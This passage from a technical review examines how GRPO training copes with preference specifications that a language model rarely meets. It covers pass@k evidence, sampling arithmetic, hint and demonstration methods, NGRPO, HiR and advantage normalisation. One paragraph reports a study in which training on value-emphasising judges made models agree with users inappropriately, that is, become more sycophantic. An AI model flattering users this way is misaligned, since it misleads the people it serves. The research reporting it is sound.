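The arithmetic of uniform groups suggests that GRPO can only make a model more reliable at what it already does in some of its sampled responses. These can succeed even when the model's single most likely response does not. In web-page tasks from *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), the model never managed to draw a line when it always took its most likely action, but it succeeded in more than half of its sampled attempts. On a set of tasks with this kind of room for improvement, five of six GRPO configurations gained between 12 and 22 percentage points.

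The best-known evidence for the claim comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly with GRPO, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up as k grew and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

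The starting models' successes seem to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that a starting model had answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. They also found that training increased the number of Minerva problems on which a model's accuracy was zero. If training had a similar effect on a preference specification, prompts that had occasionally produced a passing response would no longer produce any. A small KL penalty, with β at 0.001, did not protect the rare successes. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

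*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) reported a similar pattern. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and compute a final value. One version was trained with GRPO and another with rejection sampling, which fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. GRPO raised accuracy on sampled answers from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, and beat rejection sampling by 8 to 11 percentage points on all three sets of training prompts, with three runs for each. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the starting model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The test could hardly have shown new abilities, though, because the starting model left only two problems unsolved.

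Some accounts describe this effect as sharpening, meaning that training only makes the starting model's likely responses more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested that idea on 120 AIME problems. GRPO raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling from a sharpened version of the starting model's distribution, without training, did no better than taking the most likely token at each step. Zhang and colleagues then had the starting model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. On these problems, GRPO changed a few token choices that greatly affected the rest of the solution, and the starting model's own probabilities did not indicate which choices those were.

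There is also direct evidence against the claim that training cannot go beyond the starting model. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles that call for short programs in an invented language. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Three ways of training it with GRPO had very different results:

- With a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, the model made no progress.
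- With partial credit for each test passed, the reward improved for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- With partial credit first and the pass-or-fail reward afterwards, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

The long flat stretch in the third run is consistent with a very low pass rate. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 responses each. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would contain at least one pass, so the policy could learn from the few groups with both passes and failures while its average reward hardly moved. Sun and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that 128 attempts per puzzle did not reveal. But the pass-or-fail reward worked only after training with partial credit had brought the policy to a point where some responses passed.

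Demonstrations can help in the same way. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They also tried fine-tuning the models on a small number of solutions from a teacher model before each of three rounds of GRPO, choosing problems that the models solved only after many attempts or not at all. With this method, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. The teacher's solutions introduced new approaches, and GRPO trained the models to use them reliably.

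The dispute is about whether models gain new abilities in mathematics and coding, but many preference specifications ask for something the model can already do, such as correcting a user bluntly. *RuACT* tested this with 100 pairs, each consisting of a medical question and a criterion that none of eight earlier responses had met. The untrained model's new responses met the criterion 1.13% of the time, and 91.25% of the time when the prompt stated the criterion. For specifications like these, the obstacle is that the policy seldom samples the behaviour without an instruction, and training can bring it out in several ways.

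### How easier prompts can help

A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update from one prompt also changes its responses to others. The policy in the running example might pass 10% of the time when a user mentions the Great Wall in passing, but almost never when the user is angry and writes at length. With groups of eight, more than half of the groups for the casual remark would be mixed. If learning from them makes blunt corrections more likely on all prompts, the pass rate for the angry message might rise to 2%. About one in seven of its groups would then be mixed, and the policy could begin to learn from that prompt directly.

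Chaudhry's counting experiment tested this with a training set of only easy problems, which the starting model had solved in at least six of eight attempts. After GRPO on this set, accuracy on hard problems, which the starting model had solved at most once in eight attempts, rose from 29.0% to 40.7%. Training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems raised it to 58.0%. Rejection sampling produced no such gain on hard problems with any of the training sets. The size of the benefit from easy problems is uncertain, because overall test accuracy after easy-only training ranged from 70.0% to 77.7% across the three runs.

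Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, traced the order in which such learning happens. Their task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided structures remained difficult.

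*RuACT* tracked 931 written criteria that none of eight responses had met at the start. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, 35% of them were met by at least one of eight new responses. The untrained model met only 21% of initially unmet criteria, even with 64 new responses per question. Learning from other criteria and questions probably accounts for part of the difference. Responses that happened to meet a criterion during training could account for another part, because the 931 criteria belonged to training questions and meeting one would have raised a response's reward.

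This kind of transfer has limits. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models did well on harder versions of familiar coding problems and on new combinations of familiar skills, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. By analogy, learning to correct casual remarks should help with angry messages if the same short correction suits both, but should help less if the angry messages need a response that casual remarks never elicit.

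### Specifications ranked by difficulty

No published study appears to rank preference specifications by how often a starting model meets them, train on each with a pass-or-fail judge, and report which ones the model learns. Such a study would show the starting pass rate at which learning begins to fail, and whether that rate matches the arithmetic above.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It grouped written criteria from easy to very hard according to the starting model's pass rate, then trained Qwen3.5-4B using two versions of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. One version used the usual weighted sum of criteria as its reward. The other treated the criteria like exam questions of differing difficulty and estimated a single quality score from the pattern of passes and fails. The second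 version scored 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points higher on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science. Each condition had only one training run. Both rewards also gave credit for meeting some of the criteria, unlike an all-or-nothing verdict.

*MDP-GRPO* (2026) sorted instruction-following prompts by their number of constraints, from one to six, and counted a response as successful only if it met them all. The starting model's success rate fell below 10% by four constraints. With five constraints, ordinary GRPO reached about 12%, and a variant designed for rare successes reached about 20%. The improvement came mainly from constraints that are easy to check, such as format, punctuation and length. Success on constraints that depended on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language, improved little.

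Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did train on specifications of values. They used GRPO on a three-billion-parameter model, with a judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed versions. The researchers chose values that tend to make a judge favour sycophancy, the subject of the experiment, and did not rank them by how hard they were to satisfy.

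## Ways to get a training signal from a specification that is rarely met

### Sampling more responses

The simplest remedy is to keep sampling until a response passes. If each response passes with probability p, then n responses contain at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an even chance of a pass, n has to be at least

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

The table shows this number rounded up to whole responses, along with the number needed for a 90% chance. Both are calculated for a judge that makes no mistakes.

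| True pass rate | Responses for an even chance of a pass | Responses for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

The developer uses compute both to generate each response and to judge it. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the developer would need about 693 responses to a single prompt for an even chance of at least one pass. That is three quarters of the 928 responses in a typical step of Khursheed and colleagues' constitution training.

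A larger group gives each rare pass more weight, but it does not produce more passes per response. A lone pass gets an advantage of +7.9 in a group of 64, compared with +2.65 in a group of eight. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 responses contain 1.3 passes on average, whether they form one group of 64 or eight groups of eight. In both cases, nearly every pass is in a group that also contains failures. With larger groups, the same budget covers fewer prompts or fewer updates.

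Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, measured this trade-off on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. With the same total computation, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 raised accuracy on held-out problems from 30.1% to 31.7%, a gain within the margin of error of about three percentage points. Beliaev's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so rare passes could not get the extra weight described above from the larger groups.

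DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses extra samples to replace uniform groups, in which every response receives the same reward. Its dynamic sampling discards these groups and draws new ones until the batch contains only mixed groups, so the number of groups that contribute to each update stays constant. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 2%, a batch of 32 mixed groups takes about 1,700 responses (54 for each mixed group), compared with 256 for an unfiltered batch of 32 groups. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 2%, about 87% of the groups that survive the filter come from the easier half. Prompts with a pass rate of zero never enter a batch.

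The measured benefit of filtering is modest. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. With one attempt per problem, GRPO and DAPO both solved about 10%. With 16 attempts, DAPO solved 29.8% and GRPO 26.8%, and with 256 attempts both solved 53.3%. Beliaev used a cruder filter that dropped problems the starting model almost never solved, and accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 30.1% for ordinary GRPO. Filtering can save computation and steady the updates, but the model cannot learn from the prompts that are removed.

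### Learning from groups in which every response fails

NGRPO, the method that Nan and colleagues propose, keeps the all-fail groups and gives them a negative advantage. It adds one imaginary pass to the verdicts before computing the mean and standard deviation. No such response exists, so nothing is reinforced in its place, but the real responses now fall below the average. In an all-fail group of G responses, each advantage becomes

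−1/√G

For a group of eight, this is −0.35. The imaginary pass also changes mixed groups. With one real pass among eight responses, the advantage of the pass falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and that of each fail goes from −0.38 to −0.53. (Nan and colleagues give +1.76 and −0.50 because their worked example uses the sample standard deviation.)

The method needs no extra samples or reference solution, but penalising a failure does not show the policy what to do instead. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this weakness from how a model chooses tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, regardless of which token would have been right.

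Suppose that replies to the remark about the Great Wall open with praise 60% of the time, a hedge 38% of the time and a flat correction 2% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each opening as a single token. An update that lowers praise from 60% to 51% raises hedging from 38% to 47%, but raises correction only from 2.00% to 2.08%. When a hedge then fails, the next update moves most of the probability that hedging loses back to praise.

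Over a very large number of samples, penalising failures makes passing more likely on average, because a policy's probabilities sum to 1 and lowering the probability of all failures must raise the probability of passing. This effect shrinks as the pass rate falls and disappears when the pass rate is zero. At a pass rate of 2%, probability mostly moves back and forth between different ways of failing.

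Constantly pushing the policy in one direction can also damage it. An earlier method, PSR-NSR, gives every fail an advantage of −1 and every pass +0.1. Nan and colleagues found that this could make training collapse, with a sharp rise in incorrect answers. To prevent this, NGRPO scales the advantages within each group and clips updates more tightly for fails (ε = 0.16) than for passes (ε = 0.24).

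On the 2025 AIME, NGRPO solved 10.9% of problems with one attempt and 60.0% with 256 attempts, compared with GRPO's 10.0% and 53.3%. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference at 256 attempts is two problems. Nan and colleagues also combined the results for 1 to 256 attempts into one score. GRPO scored 28.3 and NGRPO 31.3. A version with the imaginary pass and the new clipping limits, but without the all-fail groups, scored 30.5. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from changes to how the policy learned from mixed groups, compared with about two thirds on AMC, another set of competition problems.

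Luo and colleagues reuse earlier successes to give the policy a target when every response in a group fails. Their method stores up to three passing responses for each problem. When a later group contains no pass, the method gives a copy of the model the problem and one of the stored responses. Training then moves the policy's token probabilities, at each point in its failed response, towards those of the copy. On science questions and tool use with Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 79.5%, compared with 74.9% without the store. Ordinary GRPO averaged 63.0% in the same researchers' run and 70.0% in an earlier run by another research group. A single pass can help with many later groups for the same problem, but the store is empty for any problem that has never produced one.

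### Making passes more likely during training

Other methods temporarily make the task easier. When all eight responses to a mathematics problem fail, GHPO, from Liu and colleagues, adds the first 25% of a written solution to the prompt. If the model still fails in later stages, GHPO lengthens this hint to 50% and then 75% of the solution. It leaves the prompt unchanged if at least one of the eight responses succeeds.

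Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,300 problems and tested it without hints. GHPO averaged 44.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for ordinary GRPO. A staged curriculum that always supplied half the solution for the harder problems averaged 42.2%, so adapting the hints to the model's failures helped. Even late in training, however, the model could not solve about 60% of the problems in a batch without a hint.

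Beliaev's AdaPrefix-GRPO also uses partial solutions, but it places the beginning of a correct solution at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. A longer beginning makes a pass more likely, so the method adjusts the length throughout training to keep the pass rate near 50%, where groups contain the most pass-fail pairs.

The adjustment uses the two most recent measurements. Let ℓ be the share of the solution supplied and q the resulting pass rate. The next length is

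ℓ_next = ℓ_now + (0.5 − q_now) × (ℓ_now − ℓ_before) / (q_now − q_before)

If supplying 40% of the solution gave a pass rate of 42%, and supplying 44% gave 46%, the formula sets the next length to 48%. The method calculates this length every ten updates for all problems together, then supplies somewhat more of the solution for problems that were harder at the start of training. During roughly the last fifth of training, it reduces the supplied portion to zero.

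The table shows Beliaev's results for Qwen3-1.7B on held-out problems. All the trained models used the same amount of computation, not counting AdaPrefix-GRPO's initial measurements of difficulty, and none received help during the test.

| Training method | Problems solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Partial solutions of fixed lengths | 36.2% |
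| Partial solutions that shorten on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% |

Keeping the pass rate near 50% mattered more than supplying partial solutions as such. When Beliaev lowered the target pass rate from 50% to 12.5%, accuracy fell to 41.9%, and with a target of 87.5% it was 43.8%. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results. The gain over GRPO was largest for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at 22 percentage points, and was 9 points for one with 4 billion.

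Developers can help a model meet a preference specification by putting the specification in the prompt, an option that mathematics problems don't offer. *RuACT* measured a 91% success rate with a medical criterion in the prompt, compared with an original rate of about 1%. At 91%, more than half of all groups of eight would contain both responses that meet the criterion and responses that don't, compared with about 9% of groups at the original rate.

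The prompt helps less when the goal is broad. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research, with a stronger model scoring the results. Rewriting the task prompt in response to the stronger model's comments, without any training, achieved none of GRPO's improvement on the stories and 25% of it on the research plans. Explaining in a prompt how to write a good story is harder than telling a model to correct a false belief in the first sentence.

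The developer can also fine-tune the model on demonstrations that meet the specification, then start GRPO from the result. The demonstrations only have to make passes common enough to give GRPO a useful training signal. If they raise the pass rate from 2% to 10%, the share of groups of eight responses that contain both passes and failures rises from 15% to 57%.

Demonstrations have had mixed results. In Beliaev's comparison, they added three points to GRPO's score, about the same as the margin of error. Cai and colleagues got much larger gains in mathematics from three rounds of demonstrations and GRPO. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-5's responses to instructions with several requirements. Without any reinforcement learning afterwards, the model improved on four of seven instruction-following benchmarks and got worse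 on three.

### What remains when the help is withdrawn

GRPO makes a passing response more likely after the prompt the policy received. If that prompt contained a hint, the update affects responses to the prompt without the hint only indirectly, through the shared weights. The pass rate during training with hints can therefore be much higher than the pass rate in use.

In Beliaev's results, about half of the assisted attempts passed for most of training, but afterwards the model solved, without assistance, about 17% of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Gradually removing the partial solutions at the end of training raised accuracy on held-out problems from 44.8% to 48.2%. GRPO reached 30.1%, so most of the improvement carried over to unaided problems even without that final phase.

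AdaPrefix-GRPO trains the model only on the continuation, not on the tokens it supplies. In the running example, suppose the developer supplies the opening "That is false." Three requirements remain, and with the invented rates the pass rate rises from about 2% to 11% (0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45). About 60% of groups of eight would then contain both passes and failures, and the policy could learn to give one reason without hedging or praise. But it would never practise writing the opening, which was the hardest requirement. This may matter less in mathematics, because the steps at the end of a solution use many of the same skills as those at the beginning.

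Supplying the opening could still be worthwhile. If the policy learned to continue perfectly from it, the unaided pass rate could reach 20%, the share of replies that open correctly on their own. At that rate, 83% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures, so ordinary GRPO could teach the opening too.

Putting the specification in the prompt leaves a similar gap, because the policy can learn to follow the specification when it is present and carry on as before when it is absent. A developer can avoid this by always including it in the deployed model's prompt, which makes the prompt longer for every user. Otherwise, the developer can remove the text gradually during training, or collect passing responses written with the specification, delete it from their prompts, and fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs. Ye and Benton did not test gradual removal or this kind of fine-tuning,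 and the size of the gap for judged preferences is unknown.

### Turning failed responses into useful ones

A response that fails an instruction with many requirements may fully satisfy one with fewer. Zhang and colleagues use this in Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), which rewrites the instruction to contain only the requirements that a failed response met and gives the response a reward of 1 for the rewritten instruction. The response still counts as a failure for the original instruction, so the policy also learns which requirements determine whether a response succeeds.

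Suppose the specification in the running example is part of the prompt, and a reply reads, "That is false, but what a great thing to wonder about. The wall is too narrow to see from there." The reply fails because it praises the question. HiR would delete the rule against praise from the prompt and treat the reply as a success. With the invented rates, about 89% of replies meet at least one of the four requirements, so HiR could reuse most failures.

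In the experiments, the policy wrote six responses to each instruction, and HiR replayed two of the failures. HiR favoured varied responses early in training and responses that met more requirements later. The training set had about 17,000 instructions with at least five requirements each. Programs checked requirements such as length and format, while a language model judged style and coherence. The comparison methods used the same data with either an all-or-nothing reward or partial credit. HiR and both comparison methods build on Reinforce++, another algorithm without a value model, so the results do not compare HiR directly with GRPO.

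The table shows the average share of instructions followed in full, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.2% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 69.0% |

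HiR scored three to four points higher than the all-or-nothing reward for each model. Choosing which failures to replay at random, instead of by HiR's rule, lowered scores only slightly on most benchmarks.

HiR has two limits for preference training. First, it works only if the prompt contains the requirements. If only the judge is given the specification, the prompt has no requirements to remove, and the same response to the same prompt would count as both a failure and a success. Second, HiR removes from the instruction any requirement that the response failed to meet. A requirement that no response meets therefore never appears in a rewritten instruction, and the policy gets no example of how to satisfy it.

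*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model to revise its own failures. In the first phase, the model attempts mathematics or coding problems and a program checks the answers. After a wrong answer, the model reads its attempt and a cue to start over, then tries again. He, Kaur and colleagues then fine-tune the model on about 6,000 successful revisions. The model learns both to revise an existing attempt and to produce a full answer on its own.

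In the second phase, the fine-tuned model plays two roles. As the generator, it writes one response, y, to a problem, x. As the reviser, a frozen copy of it reads that response and a cue, c, that depends on whether the response was right. Training makes the generator's probabilities for the next token more like the reviser's at every position, by minimising

Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_reviser(· | x, y, c, y₍<t₎) )

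KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t. A single verdict now produces a separate correction for each token. In wrong responses, the largest corrections fell on a small number of tokens, including those that contained the mistaken reasoning. The method needs no group, so a response can contribute even when every other attempt at the problem would fail.

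A study by He and colleagues compared the methods on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, using the same number of generated responses for each method. The baseline they label GRPO was DAPO.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | First phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.8% | 53.1% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 41.1% | 44.8% | 50.3% | 51.5% |

Self-Distillation Zero clearly had the higher averages, but DAPO did better on new problems from the same collection as the mathematics training data, by 2.5 points with Qwen and 1.6 with Olmo. He and colleagues note that GRPO might improve with more passes through the data than their budget allowed. Most of Self-Distillation Zero's improvement came from its first phase, which works only if some revisions succeed. When they skipped that phase, the second barely helped.

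### Which remedies suit preferences

Most of these results come from mathematics, where a correct solution exists before training starts. A preference usually comes with no reference response, but more sampling, dynamic sampling, NGRPO and a store of past successes don't need one. They work from verdicts alone, so a developer can use them unchanged with a judge. They make sense for a specification met about 2% of the time. At 0.1%, the amount of sampling needed becomes hard to justify, and at zero there are no passes for any of them to learn from.

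GHPO and AdaPrefix-GRPO transfer less easily. The developer could write a passing reply for each prompt and cut it into hints or openings, but the complete reply can serve directly as a demonstration. A demonstration also teaches the policy to write the opening, which AdaPrefix-GRPO does not, and there are no hints or openings to withdraw later. The one advantage of partial replies is that the policy finishes them in its own words, so it copies less of the writer's style. GRPO would largely preserve any habits the policy had copied from demonstrations.

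For preferences, the written specification can serve much the same purpose as a reference solution, provided that the model follows it when it is in the prompt. A developer could add the specification to the prompt, keep the replies that the judge passes, fine-tune the model on them with the specification removed, and then run GRPO on the ordinary prompts. Revision in the style of Self-Distillation Zero (He et al.) could supply further examples, with the specification telling the model what to fix. The paper leaves tasks without automatically checkable answers to future work, so this use is a reasonable extension of the method but has not been tested directly.

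HiR has the most relevant evidence, because a language model judged some of the requirements used in its experiments. But HiR suits a model that will receive its requirements in the prompt, so it is a poor fit for a preference that the model should show without being told.

If the model fails even with the specification in its prompt, more sampling is unlikely to help. The developer then needs demonstrations from people or a stronger model, and should check whether an honest response can meet the specification at all.

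## Why training becomes unstable when passes are rare

GRPO can learn from a policy that passes only occasionally, but very few responses determine each update. With 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, a training step produces 256 responses. At a pass rate of 2%, about five of them pass, compared with 128 at a pass rate of 50%.

### The weight of a lone pass

A lone pass in a group of G responses has an advantage of √(G − 1), which gives the earlier figures of 2.65 for eight responses and 7.9 for 64. GRPO then averages over the group, which divides the advantage by G, so the lone pass has a weight of 0.33 in the update from a group of eight and 0.12 from a group of 64.

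Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula for the update from any mixed group with k passes, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and response length:

update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the fails)

A response's direction is the change to the model's parameters that would make that response more likely. When four responses in a group of eight pass, each pass's direction has a weight of 0.125 in the update, for a total of 0.5. When only one passes, its weight is 2.65 times as large as that of each of those four, although its group's update has a smaller weight overall.

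The lower weight in a group of 64 applies when the number of prompts stays the same, which requires the developer to generate eight times as many responses. With a fixed budget of 256 responses, a step has either 32 groups of eight or four groups of 64. A lone pass then has a weight of 0.010 in the whole step's update with groups of eight, and 0.031 with groups of 64. Larger groups therefore make a step depend more on single responses unless the budget grows too.

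When only one response in a group passes, all its tokens get the same advantage, so the update reinforces its accidental features along with the ones that made it pass. If the judge passed the response by mistake, the update still reinforces it. Suppose that 10% of the policy's replies about the Great Wall contain an exclamation mark, and that this has no bearing on whether they pass. In a step with five passes, there is an 8% chance that two or more of the passing replies contain an exclamation mark. Exclamation marks would then be at least four times as common among those passes as among the policy's replies in general, and the update would reinforce them. With 128 passes, a coincidence of that size would practically never happen.

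Some features of a response are associated with passing only by chance. Over many steps, the updates they cause push the policy in both directions and tend to cancel out, while features that help a response pass are reinforced repeatedly. With few passes per step, the policy can drift a long way before the chance updates cancel. It may also stop producing some style of reply altogether, leaving no samples from which to relearn it.

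### Swings in the number of useful prompts

At a 2% pass rate, a group of eight has a 0.149 chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both passes and failures. A step with 32 prompts therefore has about five mixed groups on average, with a standard deviation of √(32 × 0.149 × 0.851), or 2.0. At a 50% pass rate, the average is 31.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5. About one step in 175 has no mixed groups at a 2% pass rate, compared with three in four at 0.1%.

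The part of the update that consistently pushes the model towards passing grows in proportion to the number of mixed groups, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. A step with eight mixed groups therefore has twice the signal-to-noise ratio of a step with two.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that updates are mostly noise even with many more mixed groups. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of eight, discarded the uniform groups, and varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096. If an update is mostly noise, quadrupling the number of prompts should halve its size. The updates shrank at almost exactly that rate between 64 and 1,024 prompts. An update from five mixed groups should be noisier still.

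The best learning rate also depends on batch size. Li and colleagues kept learning per response roughly constant by raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of responses. If that rule held for very small batches, which they did not test, a step with nine mixed groups would need three times the learning rate of a step with one. A run normally uses the same rate for both. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of mixed groups constant, but it requires extra responses, and at a 2% pass rate 93% of those groups would still have only one pass.

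### The debate over dividing by the standard deviation

A lone pass gets a large advantage partly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly all verdicts agree. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this division a bias because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than those in between. They note that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually across the whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the prompts unchanged.

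The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation or by response length. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a long failing response over more tokens, which favours long failures over short ones.

In Bay and Yearick's formula, removing the standard deviation squares the weight of the update:

| Passes in the group | Weight with GRPO | Weight with Dr. GRPO |
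|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 64 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 32 of 64 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In a group of eight responses, a group with only one pass has 66% of the weight of a group split evenly between passes and failures under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. In groups of 64, the figures are 25% under GRPO and 6% under Dr. GRPO.

Uniform groups make the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO smaller. With groups of eight, switching to Dr. GRPO would reduce the weight of a prompt with a 2% pass rate, relative to a prompt at 50%, by a little over a quarter. With very large groups, the reduction would be nearly three quarters. The reduction is smaller with small groups because they seldom contain a rare pass under either method. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs groups of 69 to get 95% of the push it would get in a very large group, while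 a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs groups of 11.

*DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO gives too little weight to questions that the policy rarely passes, because it still weights each question by p(1 − p), which is close to zero for them. Liu, Chen and colleagues measure weight differently. They want every percentage point of improvement to count equally, as it does under Dr. GRPO. *DisCO* considers the weight on the contrast between passes and fails, which GRPO reduces when passes are rare and Dr. GRPO reduces further.

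Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more when pass rates differ between prompts. If every prompt has a 2% pass rate, nearly all groups of eight with both passes and failures have exactly one pass and therefore the same standard deviation, 0.33. Dividing by it has almost the same effect as tripling the learning rate. When a run combines a rarely met specification with easier tasks, as Khursheed and colleagues did with their constitution, dividing gives the rare specification more influence relative to the other tasks. But it enlarges the accidental part of a lone pass's update by the same factor as the useful part, so it doesn't make those updates more reliable.

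*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adjust the step size for each prompt. The paper shows that when a prompt's verdicts vary little, the slope of its pass rate changes little as the weights move. The optimiser can therefore take a larger step on that prompt without overshooting, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the step larger. The proof assumes that each question has a single correct answer and that training computes the exact direction of improvement for each question. The second assumption is a serious limitation when passes are rare, because the direction estimated from one passing response can be far from exact.

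The experiments give some support to both sides:

- Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. They removed both divisions together, and the shorter answers probably come from removing the one by length.
- Ge and colleagues found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, mainly in the middle of training. At 7 billion parameters there was no clear difference.
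- Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable pass rate. The average pass rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Their simulated responses have no accidental features, so the result shows the benefit of the extra weight without its main cost.
- *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and a correct format. The starting model used the correct format 5% of the time. Averaged over five runs, GRPO raised this to 76%, while GRPO without the division ended at 0%. Accuracy was similar, at 30% and 29%.

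The *GDPO* result is the most relevant to a requirement that is rarely met. It supports keeping the division when another reward competes with the one for that requirement, but it does not show what would happen if the whole specification received a single verdict.

### Losing the less common ways to pass

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to correct responses that are missing from the sampled group. An update that raises the probability of the sampled passes has to lower the probability of other responses, including some that would also have passed. The total pass rate can therefore rise while less common ways of passing become less likely.

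Let q be the pass rate and τ the probability of passing in one particular uncommon way. The chance that a group of G is mixed but contains no example of that way is

(1 − τ)^G − (q − τ)^G − (1 − q)^G

Suppose a policy passes 20% of the time, and 1% of all its replies pass in an uncommon way, perhaps by comparing the Great Wall to a human hair seen from far away. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no uncommon pass is 30% with groups of two, 75% with groups of eight, 82% with groups of 16 and 53% with groups of 64. In very small groups, the replies often all pass or all fail, which produces no update, while very large groups usually include an uncommon pass. Developers commonly use sizes in between, where updates that miss the uncommon pass are more likely.

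Plyusov and colleagues describe how updates from small samples can lose a rare response long before training settles. This is compatible with Vojnovic and Yun's result that passing responses keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference model, because that result describes the policy at which training with a KL penalty finally settles.

They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several group sizes. The table shows the average share of problems solved on six benchmarks.

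| Method | Group size | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
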